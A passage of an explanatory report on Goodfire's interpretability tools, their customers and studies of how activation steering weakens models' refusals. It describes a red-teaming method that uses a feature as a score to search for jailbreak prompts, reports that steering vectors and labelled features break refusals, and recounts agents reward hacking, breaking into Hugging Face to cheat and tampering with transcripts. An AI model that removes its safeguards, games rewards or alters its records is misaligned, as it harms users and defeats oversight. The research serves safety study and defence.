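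The work was possible because the nonprofit institute Ai2 publishes its Olmo models along with their training data. Ai2 says that Goodfire could change one part of the training process and compare the result with Ai2's official versions. Customers who fine-tune an open-weight model can check their own data this way, but not the data that the model's developer used.

### Using internal signals as a training reward

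Goodfire has also used activations to grade a model's answers during training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes using this method to reduce hallucinations, or false statements, in Google's Gemma 3 12B. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and adjusts its weights to make them more likely. Checking facts is expensive because a grader has to search the web for every claim. But a model's activations often indicate that a claim may be false even when its wording sounds confident, so a probe can do most of the grading.

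The method has four steps:

1. Gemma answered questions on subjects such as law and biology, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, marked each factual claim as supported or false.
2. The team trained one probe to find claims in Gemma's text and another to estimate whether each claim was false.
3. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to choose in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it.
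4. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's verdicts, scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic.

Rewarding a model for satisfying a probe could teach it to fool the probe. To make that harder, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text. The model in training could therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by rearranging its activations. Prasad and colleagues found that it learned the intended behavior instead of evading the probes, though they warn that longer training might change this. Researchers disagree about whether anyone should train on such signals at all.

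Goodfire advertises 58% fewer hallucinations, but most of the reduction comes from a system around the model that corrects its answers. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing accounted for 35 percentage points, apparently because they made the model more careful afterward. Repairing the flagged claims accounted for 13 points, and the newly trained weights, used alone, accounted for 10. Reaching 58% also required generating 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and keeping the best.

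Gemma without the training, but with the same probes and inserted corrections, reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, so more than half of the headline reduction didn't depend on the training. A customer who took only the new weights would see about 10% fewer hallucinations. Even with the full system, the probes caught 56% of the false claims. Gemma corrected 22% of those, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest.

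The savings are easier to accept. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the grader for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, roughly 90 times the probes' cost of about $3,800. The estimate excludes the cost of the Gemini labels used to train the probes.

The team checked that the model wasn't just making fewer claims, and it made about 63 per answer both before and after training. Goodfire's home page says that standard benchmarks showed no degradation, which is nearly right. MMLU accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, while the other nine scores moved by a point or less. One weakness is that Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final results, so any consistent mistakes it makes would go unnoticed. The researchers audited samples by hand to reduce that risk.

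### What Silico costs

Cognitive Revolution gives the price as $1,000 per seat per month. Goodfire also sells its expertise by sending its researchers to work with companies, and those engagements can cost seven figures.

The subscription includes credits that pay for the agent's work and for rented graphics processors. Customers who connect their own machines pay nothing extra for computing. Balsam said the credits cover about five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or $23 to $46 each, and that he hoped to double the number of experiments within a month or two. Goodfire also offered half price for the first two months and planned grants for safety researchers. Balsam said the company isn't making significant money at this price, so the price may not last.

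Ember's token limits kept any one customer's fees below about $50,000 a year, and a Silico seat costs $12,000. But Ember's fees grew with a product's traffic, while Silico is a research expense that a company can stop paying once it has fixed its model. Balsam expects the large engagements to continue because skilled people get more out of the agent and Goodfire's staff are the most skilled at this work.

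### Whether the leading labs sell this kind of control

As of early December 2026, no frontier lab is known to sell feature-level control of its own models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let customers write prompts, choose among models and do some fine-tuning, but customers cannot set the value of a feature or neuron in Claude, GPT or Gemini. The closest the public has come to such control was Golden Gate Claude, which was available for 24 hours in 2024, but Anthropic had already steered that model and users could only talk to it.

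Balsam said that Anthropic and Google use probes on their models' activations as safeguards, for instance to decide when Anthropic should hand a request from its most capable model to a less capable one. Customers see the effects but can't access the probes. Selling access to a model's internals would raise problems that vendors of open-weight models don't face. Customers who could adjust features could turn down the ones that keep the model safe, and could learn things about its internals that the lab treats as trade secrets.

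According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in the months before November 2026 about an acquisition or a partnership. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote Goodfire's neuron study.

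## What customers buy these products for

Nearly all public information about who uses these tools concerns Goodfire's customers and partners, and Goodfire wrote most of it. Some of these customers and partners change a model's answers. Others only read its activations, look for faults in its training data, or try to learn about biology from it. The best-documented deployment, at the Japanese internet company Rakuten, reads activations and doesn't steer the model.

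### Steering as a way to test models

When Goodfire opened Ember in December 2024, it named three early partners: Rakuten; Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception; and Haize Labs, a startup that looks for ways to make AI systems fail. Goodfire said some partners were steering models by turning up relevant features to raise scores on safety benchmarks. It said others were extracting scientific knowledge from specialized models or investigating how a model represents personal information. Goodfire didn't say which partner did what, and it gave no scores.

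Contrary Research, which credits Haize Labs for its illustration, describes two ways to use Ember for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). In the first, the tester steers the model toward features linked to harmful content and sees what it produces. Off-target effects matter less here than in the hotel's booking assistant, because no customer reads the answers. But no prompt reproduces a steered state exactly, so the test is weak evidence of what an ordinary user could get from the model.

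The second way avoids that problem by using a feature as a score. A search program repeatedly rewrites a prompt, using the feature's value to choose the versions that lead the model toward harmful behavior. The resulting prompt is ordinary text, so the tester can then try it on closed models that outsiders can't steer. Finding the prompt requires only read access to the internals of one model.

It is not clear how much of this Haize Labs did or what results it got. Goodfire's announcement also does not say what Apollo used Ember for. Contrary Research credits the early partners with higher safety scores, faster audits of personal information and new scientific insights, but its list closely follows Goodfire's announcement. Contrary Research also dates the partnerships to before 2024, which can't be right because it says Goodfire was founded in June 2024.

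A larger group tried the API at the Reprogramming AI Models hackathon in November 2024, a month before Ember opened. According to Contrary Research, more than 200 researchers in 15 countries used it to detect adversarial attacks, make models unlearn hazardous behavior and prototype safety features. This is one of the few public figures on how many people used Goodfire's tools. It shows that researchers were curious about the tools, but not that companies would pay for them.

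### Rakuten's filter for personal information

The messages customers type to Rakuten's AI agents can contain names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. Rakuten wanted to remove these before sending the messages to the outside firms that provide its models. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), written by staff of both companies, describes the filter they built.

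The filter relies on probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations without changing them. Rakuten could not read the activations of models that other companies run, so it set up a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, to read every message alongside the main one. An SAE with 32,768 features converts the second model's layer 12 activation for each token into feature values. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, then labels the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number or an email address, or as none of these. Labeling each token lets the software remove the personal details and leave the rest of the message intact.

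Rakuten could not train the probes on its customers' real personal data, so the team trained them on messages that a language model had written and then tested them on real ones. The filter also had to work in both Japanese and English. Bissell told Latent Space that Japanese text, which models split into tokens in unusual ways, caused many bugs.

The team compared the SAE probe with probes that read the raw activations and with DeBERTa, a small language model they had fine-tuned for the task. The SAE probe lost less accuracy than the raw-activation probes when tested on real messages instead of invented ones. It tied with DeBERTa when a method had to mark the exact boundaries of each item, and did worse than DeBERTa when marking at least half of the item was enough.

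Goodfire's headline comparison is with a different rival, a language model that receives an instruction to find the personal information. The measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged items that really are personal information, and recall (R), the share of personal information that the filter flags. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51% when the team asked it to do the task, while the probe on its activations scored 96%. This is good evidence that a small model can represent something internally that it fails to report when asked. But missed items matter more to Rakuten than false alarms, and F1 doesn't separate the two. A filter that scores 96% could miss nothing, or it could miss nearly 8% of the personal information if every flag is correct.

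Goodfire reports that the probe was about as accurate as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, and about 10 and 500 times cheaper, respectively. *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a Goodfire page for prospective customers, instead gives 15 times for GPT-5 Mini and does not explain the difference. The probe is cheaper because it runs on a small model that writes no output. But the fine-tuned DeBERTa model was at least as accurate, and it should have been cheaper still because DeBERTa is considerably smaller than Llama. Goodfire concedes that a customer should sometimes choose fine-tuning. It argues that a company can add a new probe for each new rule at almost no extra cost, without retraining a model and risking what it already does well.

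Rakuten put the filter into service, and Goodfire calls this the first known use of SAEs as a safeguard on a company's language models. Deng, Goodfire's head of product, told Latent Space in February 2026 that the filter checked all users' queries every day. The 44 million in Goodfire's title is the number of people who use Rakuten's services in Japan each month, and Goodfire does not say how many of them talk to the agents.

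### When a plain probe is enough

Rakuten's result was unexpected because earlier studies had mostly found that probes on raw activations do as well as probes on SAE features, or better. Goodfire suggested several possible reasons, including the differences between synthetic and real messages, its SAE's small dictionary, and the Japanese text, which Llama 3.1 8B was not built to support. In a separate English-only comparison, the SAE probe had no advantage.

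Deng gave a similar account of Goodfire's other projects. When the company tried to detect hallucinations, harmful intent or personal information, classifiers trained on raw activations (probes) often did better than those trained on SAE features. She said probes usually did better when the data was good, and attributed the exception at Rakuten to its noisy data, since an SAE learns its features from ordinary text without using the labels. Bissell added that an SAE's features are whatever its training happens to produce, so someone who already knows what to look for is often better off training a probe for it.

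This result agrees with AxBench, in which a simple difference of averages detected concepts far better than SAE features chosen by label. It also weakens the business case for selling a dictionary of features, because a company with clean examples and an open-weight model can train its own probe. The dictionary helps most when the examples are poor or the company doesn't yet know what it wants to find.

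### Detecting agents that cheat

Goodfire's newer monitoring work is for companies that train AI agents. During training, developers reward agents for passing some check, and an agent sometimes learns to pass it without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer key. This is called reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and test. The paper covers three of the most capable open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for agents.

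Those rates depend on what counts as hacking. Goodfire's examples include copying a memorized solution when told to work the problem out, which is plainly cheating. They also include recognizing that a task is an evaluation and reasoning about its hidden tests, which an honest programmer might do too.

To find a signal for reward hacking, the researchers wrote two sets of simple code examples and subtracted the model's average activations on one set from its average activations on the other. Steering vectors are computed the same way, but the researchers used the resulting direction to read the model, not to change it. They checked what the direction meant by searching internet text for the passages where its value was highest. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to be fast in speed tests but not in ordinary use. Another described an AI system that turned aerial photos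 into maps and hid in the maps the information it needed to turn them back. Neither passage is about cheating on a coding task, so the direction seems to represent gaming a measure more generally.

Goodfire says its probes caught hacking that a language model missed when reading the agents' written reasoning, and that the probes also worked well on data they weren't trained on. Monitors that don't rely on the written record are useful because agents can alter it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

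Probes also save money. Checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the first can double the cost of running the agent, whereas a probe on the agent's own activations adds very little. The saving is larger than Rakuten's, because Rakuten had to run a separate model to get activations. Goodfire mentions that Anthropic went through 481 million transcripts while investigating security incidents. At a couple of thousand tokens each, Goodfire calculates, reading them would be like reading *War and Peace* more than a million times.

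A buyer would need to know how often such a probe raises false alarms as well as how much hacking it catches. Where 96% of runs contain hacking, a probe that flags every run is right 96% of the time. The buyer also has to be able to act on the alarm. Goodfire suggests stopping a run during a hack, or finding and fixing the broken tests and impossible tasks that encourage hacking before training continues. Only companies that train agents can do the second, and they are a much smaller market than the one for chatbots.

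Goodfire also uses activation monitors itself. Balsam told Cognitive Revolution that the safeguards on Silico, Goodfire's research agent, include these monitors and language models acting as judges. He said building the safeguards was easier than deciding when to apply them without hindering legitimate science.

### Tracing a fault to its training data

The best outside description of Goodfire's data debugging comes from Ai2, the institute behind the Olmo models. In September 2026, Ai2 explained how Goodfire had used its data. In one case, Olmo 3 had become more willing after preference training to answer harmful requests presented as part of a story. A refusal benchmark had already revealed the problem, so the task was to find its cause.

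Goodfire traced part of the behavior to training pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one did not. Ai2 publishes the model's training data, training recipes and intermediate versions, so the researchers could change only those examples and attribute any difference in behavior to that change. Few commercial models would allow a test this well controlled.

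Ai2 describes Goodfire as a user of its open models, not as a company it hired, so the case shows what the method can do but isn't evidence that anyone paid for it. Ai2 also has a reason to publicize the work, since it wants to show the value of releasing everything. Its account helps confirm how the work was done, but it relays Goodfire's results and quotes two of Goodfire's researchers, so it doesn't independently measure the results.

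Commercial users are beginning to appear, but the only information on them comes from Balsam. He said that Prime Intellect, an AI company, uses Silico to automate the later stages of training, and that Baseten, which hosts models for other businesses, uses it to study how to shrink the memory a model keeps of the text it has read. He also described a user whose reinforcement-learning run collapsed, so the model began every answer with the same token. Editing the weights restored the variety, and the user didn't have to pay to run the training again. Balsam also said that Goodfire had repeated its data-debugging results on models the size of Kimi K3 and GLM.

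### Learning biology from a genome model

Customers have a stronger reason to look inside scientific models than inside chatbots. They can at least ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, but a model trained on DNA can't explain its output in words. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, trained such a model, Evo 2, on genomes from every branch of life, and announced a partnership with Goodfire in February 2025.

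Goodfire trained an SAE on layer 26 of Evo 2, and Contrary Research reports that some of the SAE's features matched known biological structures. Some marked the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that a cell keeps when it makes a protein, and introns, the parts it cuts out. Others marked places where proteins attach to DNA to turn genes on or off, or viral DNA left in bacterial genomes. No one had trained Evo 2 specifically to find any of these. To test the labels, the team compared where each feature was active with existing genome annotations, and most features had high F1 scores.

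This is better validation than the labels on a language model's features usually get, because biologists had made the annotations for other purposes. But it covers only what biologists already know. A feature that matches no annotation might be a discovery or an accident of training, and only laboratory work can show which. Goodfire's later search for the tree of life in Evo 2 has the same strength and limit. The researchers expected that a model trained to predict genomes would have to learn how species are related, and they found those relationships in Evo 2's activations. According to Cognitive Revolution, the Evo 2 paper has since appeared in *Nature*, which makes this the only partnership with results in a major scientific journal.

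Goodfire's work with Prima Mente, a startup that studies brain diseases, led to a claim of a new discovery. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes Prima Mente as one of Goodfire's first customers. The startup's model reads epigenetic data, which record the chemical marks that affect how genes are used. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, published in February 2026, says the company identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by examining the model. It calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model, but gives no patient numbers or accuracy figures. A biomarker is useful only after it works on patients whose data the model has not processed.

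Scientific customers also want to know whether a model gets its answers for the right reasons. Bissell gave the example of a genomics model that appears to predict an outcome from a person's genes but actually relies on the person's ancestry, which correlates with that outcome. A hospital would want to know that before using the model on its patients. Goodfire lists the Mayo Clinic as a partner for this kind of work, and in 2025 it announced another partnership with Radical AI, a materials science company.

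Steering also has uses in science. Reticular AI, a startup founded in 2024, steers features in a protein model to change how much of a protein's surface is exposed to water without changing the input sequence. Balsam said that Goodfire can control the number of blades in a propeller-shaped protein by pushing activations along a curve. Users can't easily get either result by prompting a protein model, so steering faces less competition from prompting here than it does in chatbots.

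### Whether customers pay more for reading than for steering

Judging by the products offered, customers seem to have found more use for reading a model's internals than for steering with them. Goodfire began in 2024 with a chat page and an API built around steering, which it withdrew in February 2026. In its funding announcement that month, the company named model design and scientific discovery as the two main uses of its platform. Its examples of model design were training pipelines and monitors, and steering a finished chatbot was not among them.

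Deng, a Goodfire staff member, said that the steering API fell short of prompting and fine-tuning, and that the company went back to research to find out why. She also recalled that when Goodfire was about three months old, health care institutions contacted it because they had trained capable models and wanted to know what the models were doing. Nobody at Goodfire had worked with such models before. The company was promoting steering at the time and had not sought these customers.

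The difference makes sense given the customers' alternatives. A business that wants a friendlier chatbot can add a sentence to the prompt for almost nothing. A business that wants to check every message can use a language model as a judge, but by Goodfire's figures a comparable judge costs 10 to 500 times as much as a probe. Customers who use a genome model may have no alternative to examining its internals.

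There is little evidence on whether customers pay more for reading. A probe takes little compute to run and, with good data, is easy to build, so reading could be popular without bringing a vendor much money. The leading labs already use probes as safeguards and have the staff to build their own. Goodfire's largest known contracts are worth seven figures and involve its researchers working with a customer. A $1 million contract would bring in as much as 83 Silico seats for a year, or more than 20 Ember customers running at the token limit. But these contracts can combine monitoring, training and research, and Goodfire hasn't published a breakdown. By February 2026, Rakuten had moved beyond reading and was exploring with Goodfire whether the tools could help train and customize models.

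The cases also differ in who stands behind them.

| Case | What the customer or partner did | Who described the result |
|---|---|---|
| Rakuten | Read activations to remove personal information | Goodfire and Rakuten staff together |
| Haize Labs and Apollo Research | Used Ember, for purposes Goodfire did not specify | Goodfire; Contrary Research largely repeats it |
| November 2024 hackathon | Built prototypes for detection and unlearning | Contrary Research |
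| Olmo | Supplied open data for debugging | Goodfire; Ai2 relays its findings |
| Evo 2 | Looked for biological features | Goodfire and the Arc Institute, in a journal |
| Prima Mente | Looked for signs of Alzheimer's | Goodfire |
| Prime Intellect and Baseten | Used Silico for training and efficiency | Goodfire's technology chief |

No independent usage or revenue figures appear to be public for Goodfire or its smaller competitors. Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024, $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026. The last round valued it at $1.25 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, as OpenAI's staff tried to understand how their AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI's interest was in explaining a model's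 behavior, which fits the pattern among Goodfire's customers. But a valuation reflects what investors or a buyer expect the company to earn later.

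## Whether steering products weaken a model's refusals

Customers usually steer a chatbot to change its manner or format, but this can also weaken its trained refusals of harmful requests. A hotel could weaken its assistant's refusals without noticing, and someone else might steer a model specifically to remove them. Researchers have measured accidental weakening several times since 2025, and one group has published a fix. For deliberate removal, the main question is how much a commercial product adds to methods that are already free.

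### Harmless edits that led to harmful answers

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tried two steering edits that a company might use to make its own chatbot more useful. One made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests, and the other made it more likely to answer in valid JSON, a text format that other software can read. They built both steering vectors from harmless examples only and applied them to three open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. In tests with 100 requests, each edit had its intended effect on every model.

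| Model | Valid JSON, before and after steering toward JSON | Harmless requests refused, before and after steering toward compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61% → 74% | 9% → 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63% → 69% | 2% → 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 69% → 81% | 18% → 1% |

The researchers then sent the steered models 400 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick them. Both edits raised all three models' attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content. JSON steering took Llama 2 from 0% to 11.5%, or 46 harmful answers. Compliance steering took Llama 3 from 2% to 38.5%. That was a very bad trade, because the unsteered Llama 3 had refused only two of the 100 harmless requests. The edit made it answer those two, but it also added 146 harmful answers.

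Unsurprisingly, steering a model away from refusing also weakens the refusals a company wants to keep. The JSON result is more worrying, since a file format has nothing to do with safety. Xiong and colleagues trace it to the first few words of the answer. An answer that begins with "I can't help" usually continues as a refusal, while one that begins with the opening bracket of a JSON object has no obvious place for a refusal. When the researchers compared the steered and unsteered models token by token, the models' predictions differed most in the first few tokens, and the gap then shrank quickly.

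A written instruction to answer only in JSON might weaken refusals for the same reason. Xiong and colleagues compared steered models with unsteered ones, so their results show that steering weakens refusals, but not whether it weakens them more than the prompt it would replace. They also applied the vectors to every request. A conditional edit, like those Ember allowed, might do less harm if it switched off on suspicious requests.

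The researchers also tried building the compliance vector from a mix of harmless and harmful requests. In preliminary tests, this reduced the damage and kept the gain in helpfulness. They advise companies to treat a steering vector like a software patch and repeat their safety tests whenever the vector or its strength changes.

### Random directions and Goodfire's own features

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector has to represent anything in particular to weaken a model's refusals. They added random directions to the activations of several open-weight models and sent each model the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. The models refused every request without steering, but with random steering they gave harmful answers 1% to 13% of the time, depending on the model and the request. The average over 1,000 random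 directions was 4.6% on Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% on a Qwen model of similar size.

The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 features from the dictionary that Goodfire published for Llama 3.1 8B. The average was again 4.6%, so in this test a labeled feature was as likely to break a refusal as a random direction. In a separate test on a single request, features broke the refusal 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random directions.

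An ordinary quality check would not have caught the problem, because random steering at the strength used in the larger test lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by less than one point. The researchers counted incoherent answers as safe, so the harmful answers in their figures are readable ones. A language model judged the answers, and people who checked its verdicts found that 94% of the answers it had called harmful were harmful.

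The results suggest that a vendor would find it very hard to identify and remove the dangerous features. Steering with 817 of the 1,000 features produced a harmful answer to at least one of the 100 requests, and the worst feature did so for 35. The paper gives two different counts, 353 and 668, for features that did so for at least five. The most effective features had labels that no reviewer would flag. A feature's effect on one kind of harmful request was also a poor guide to its effect on another. The average rate of harmful answers on Llama ranged from 0.1% for sexual content to 13% for fraud.

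Vetting features on a handful of requests would therefore miss much of the problem. If a feature breaks 4.6% of refusals, the chance that it breaks none in a test of n requests is about

(1 − 0.046)ⁿ

That is 39% for 20 requests and about 1% for 100. The vendor would have to repeat the 100-request test for every feature at each strength a customer might choose.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried this on the product itself. They used Goodfire's hosted API, with its default settings, to steer Llama 3.1 8B with a feature that had a harmless label. The model gave harmful answers to requests it would normally refuse. In one answer it said it wouldn't do what the user asked, then did it. In another it presented the harmful material as fiction. The researchers chose this feature because it had broken many refusals in their earlier test, so the case shows that a paying customer could have run into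 the problem, but not how often one would have.

### A trait's name does not predict its effect

Businesses are most likely to build steering vectors from contrasting examples of a trait. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) audited such vectors on six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using traits that included flattery, openness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. The team sent each steered model 100 harmful requests, first in plain wording and then with two simple kinds of jailbreak text added.

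On the plain requests, steering usually moved the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With jailbreak text, the changes were much larger. Depending on the trait, steering raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50.

A customer can't tell from a trait's name whether steering toward it will make an assistant too permissive or too cautious. Steering toward flattery or openness generally made models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect of an assistant that is keener to please. But steering toward coordination with other AIs made them harder to jailbreak, and so did steering toward hostility to gay rights, which also made them refuse many more harmless requests.

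Among the four Qwen models, the larger ones started with lower attack success rates but changed more under steering. If this pattern continues in larger models, the models businesses use now may be more sensitive to steering than the ones researchers have tested. But the trend comes from a single model family, and the largest model in the audit had 32 billion parameters.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

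Li and colleagues explain these effects by overlap, the same geometry that makes one feature's edit spill over into others. Earlier research had found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls refusal. Suppose that r is that direction, with length one. The model's refusal score on a token is then the amount of r in its activation, r · h, and adding a steering vector v with strength α changes it to

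new score = old score + α(r · v)

In the toy example from the first section, adding 8 units of the direction (0.6, 0.8) also moved the activation 4.8 units along (1, 0). If the refusal direction is (−1, 0), the same edit lowers the refusal score by 4.8, a change the customer didn't ask for and couldn't learn about from the label.

Xiong and colleagues describe a simple account in which the model refuses when a score like this one passes a threshold. Steering may lower the score of a borderline request below the threshold, while a blatantly harmful request scores high enough to stay above it. Jailbreak text presumably lowers the score too. This would explain why steering did much more damage in combination with jailbreaks, since both together can bring the score below the threshold when neither does alone.

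To test the idea, Li and colleagues measured the angle between each steering vector and the refusal direction, and compared it with how much the vector changed the attack success rate. On the kind of jailbreak where the effect was clearest, the angle accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, and 2% in the smallest. Judging by the reported statistics, each comparison used only about nine vectors, but the same pattern in five models is unlikely to be a coincidence.

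If overlap is the cause, removing it should help. The researchers subtracted from each vector the part that lies along the refusal direction:

v′ = v − (r · v)r

In the toy example, this correction turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8), which no longer affects the refusal score. On the five larger models, it reduced steering's effect on the attack success rate by only about 15% to 25% on average. Li and colleagues offer two reasons for the small reduction. Other studies have found that refusal depends on several directions, so a vector that doesn't overlap with one may still overlap with others. Later layers can also rebuild the removed part from what is left of the edit.

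Korznikov and colleagues' results fit this account less well. They found almost no overlap between the refusal direction and the features that broke refusals, and concluded that overlap wasn't the cause. Random directions could hardly work that way either, because two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions, like that of Llama 3.1 8B's activations, typically have an overlap of about 0.016. Korznikov and colleagues suggest instead that steering disturbs the computation that produces a refusal, so the model never fully forms one.

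Both explanations may be right, each for a different kind of edit. A vector built from examples of flattery has a consistent meaning, and part of that meaning may oppose refusal. A random vector has no such meaning, but it may disrupt the computation enough that the model answers a few requests it would otherwise refuse. It probably strengthens refusal on other requests, but this would not show in a model that already refuses everything. For customers, a large overlap with the refusal direction is a useful warning that takes almost no computing to check, but a small overlap does not prove that an edit is safe.

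### Vectors from a model with bad training

A steering vector can also transfer a fault from one model to another. When developers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, it sometimes starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) computed vectors from the difference between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the original model. They found that adding these vectors to the original could cause the same kind of misbehavior.

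On both safety tests, all six original models gave more harmful answers when steered than their fine-tuned versions did. On one test, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 2.2% of requests before any change, 0.6% after fine-tuning and 20.5% after steering. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 1.6%, 21.7% and 57.5%. The comparison slightly favors fine-tuning, because the researchers amplified the steering vectors, which pushed the models further than the training had.

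Unlike the accidental weakening a hotel would cause by steering for brevity, this effect required someone to first train a model on unsafe data. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect. This matters for companies that compute vectors from a fine-tuned model whose training data nobody has checked, or that reuse each other's vectors, since a vector is a short list of numbers that doesn't show where it came from.

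Cao and colleagues also found that harmful answers became more common as they increased the steering strength, but then fell to zero. At the strongest setting, only 4 of the model's 313 answers were coherent, so the drop didn't mean that the model had recovered its refusals. A company that counts harmful answers without checking that the others make sense could wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

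### A repair

In August 2026, two researchers from the group that ran the six-model audit published a more effective correction in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026). They kept the earlier formula, but rather than assume that the known refusal direction was the right one to subtract, they used a computer search to find the direction whose removal would best restore a model's refusals. The repaired vector had to produce nearly the same answers as the original on prompts about the trait, and it could not make the model refuse more harmless requests than it had without steering. After the subtraction, they stretched the vector back to its original length.

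The search measured refusal by the probability of words such as "cannot" and "sorry" in the first four tokens of an answer. This fits the evidence that steering weakens refusals mostly in those early tokens. The final tests scored whole answers, so a model that apologized and then complied would still have counted as a failure to refuse.

The researchers tested vectors for three traits under seven conditions, one with plain harmful requests and six with different kinds of jailbreak. The table shows average attack success rates, which are high even for some unsteered models because most conditions involve a jailbreak.

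| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Steered | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Steered, known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Steered, repaired | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Steering roughly tripled the average rate on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the repair brought it slightly below the unsteered level. The repair cut Llama's worst result from 51.2% to 8.3%, compared with 4.7% without steering. It also worked against three kinds of jailbreak that the search had not used. Subtracting one direction can't add anything new to a vector, so the rest of the original vectors must have pushed the Qwen models toward refusal, and the removed part must have outweighed that push.

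With both limits in place, the repaired vectors hardly changed refusals of everyday requests. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, they raised refusals by at most 3.2 percentage points over the unsteered model. A model could also get results like these by refusing nearly everything. When the researchers dropped both limits in a test on Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points and most of the trait disappeared.

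One extra test is close to the hotel's problem. A vector that makes Qwen 2.5 7B more concise raised the model's average attack success rate from 24.5% to 32.5%, while a repaired version lowered it to 12.2% and kept the answers just as short. Most of the increase came from jailbreaks. On plain harmful requests, the conciseness vector raised the rate from 2.4% to 4.6%, and the repaired vector brought it back to 2.6%. A hotel whose guests ask about checkout times would probably never notice the difference, but it would matter to a company with a public chatbot that strangers try to trick.

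Li and Kasneci tested the repair on three small open-weight models and only on vectors built from contrasting examples, not on SAE features like those Goodfire sold. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the repair reduced the effect of trait-strengthening vectors by about a quarter. It also failed in some cases that the averages don't show. With one trait at its strongest setting, the repaired vector still raised one jailbreak's success rate against Llama by 12.5 points over the unsteered model, compared with 47 points for the original vector.

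Each vector also needs its own repair. Removing a direction averaged from three other traits undid only about half of the damage from a flattery vector. Searching for a repair takes 90 to 120 minutes on one data-center graphics processor. The researchers used more than 1,800 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that look dangerous and 800 to 900 prompts about the trait. This is manageable for a company with one assistant and one vector. For a vendor with a dictionary of 50,000 features, repairing every feature at a single range of strengths would take about eight and a half years of processor time, at 90 minutes per feature. Combinations of features would add far more. It might be better for a vendor to test and repair only the edits customers save and put into service.

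### What a product adds for someone who wants refusals gone

Anyone who can edit an open-weight model's internals can remove its refusals. Developers can also remove them by fine-tuning the model until it complies, and Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened refusals by accident. The safety risk of customizing a model is therefore not specific to steering. Free software for both steering and fine-tuning was available before Goodfire opened for business.

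A paid product therefore adds little for someone with suitable hardware and some skill. It helps people without the hardware more, because a hosted service runs the model for them. But the host can read every request and answer, so the service is a poor choice for anyone who wants to hide what they are doing.

Silico could add more risk than Ember did, because its research agent supplies skill that customers may lack. According to Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's Dan Balsam thinks removing refusals from an open model with 8 billion parameters harms nobody, but removing the safeguards from an agent with several trillion parameters and access to a computing cluster poses a different class of risk.

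That distinction is sensible, because a more capable model can give more dangerous answers. Small models are easy to modify with free tools, but Balsam said the infrastructure for working on trillion-parameter models is one of the things his customers can't get from an ordinary coding agent. A product like Silico would therefore save someone who wanted to misuse it the most work on the most capable open-weight models. Balsam also said that capable models are now weapons for attack and defense in computer security, so Goodfire is aware of what an unrestricted one could do.

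Unlike users of free tools, a customer who asked the platform's agent to strip a large model's safeguards would have to get past Goodfire's monitors and the refusals of the Anthropic or OpenAI model that powers the agent. No public test shows how often that would succeed. Goodfire also has to allow some of this work, because researchers need to edit refusals to study how they fail or to strengthen them.

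### Ember's safeguards

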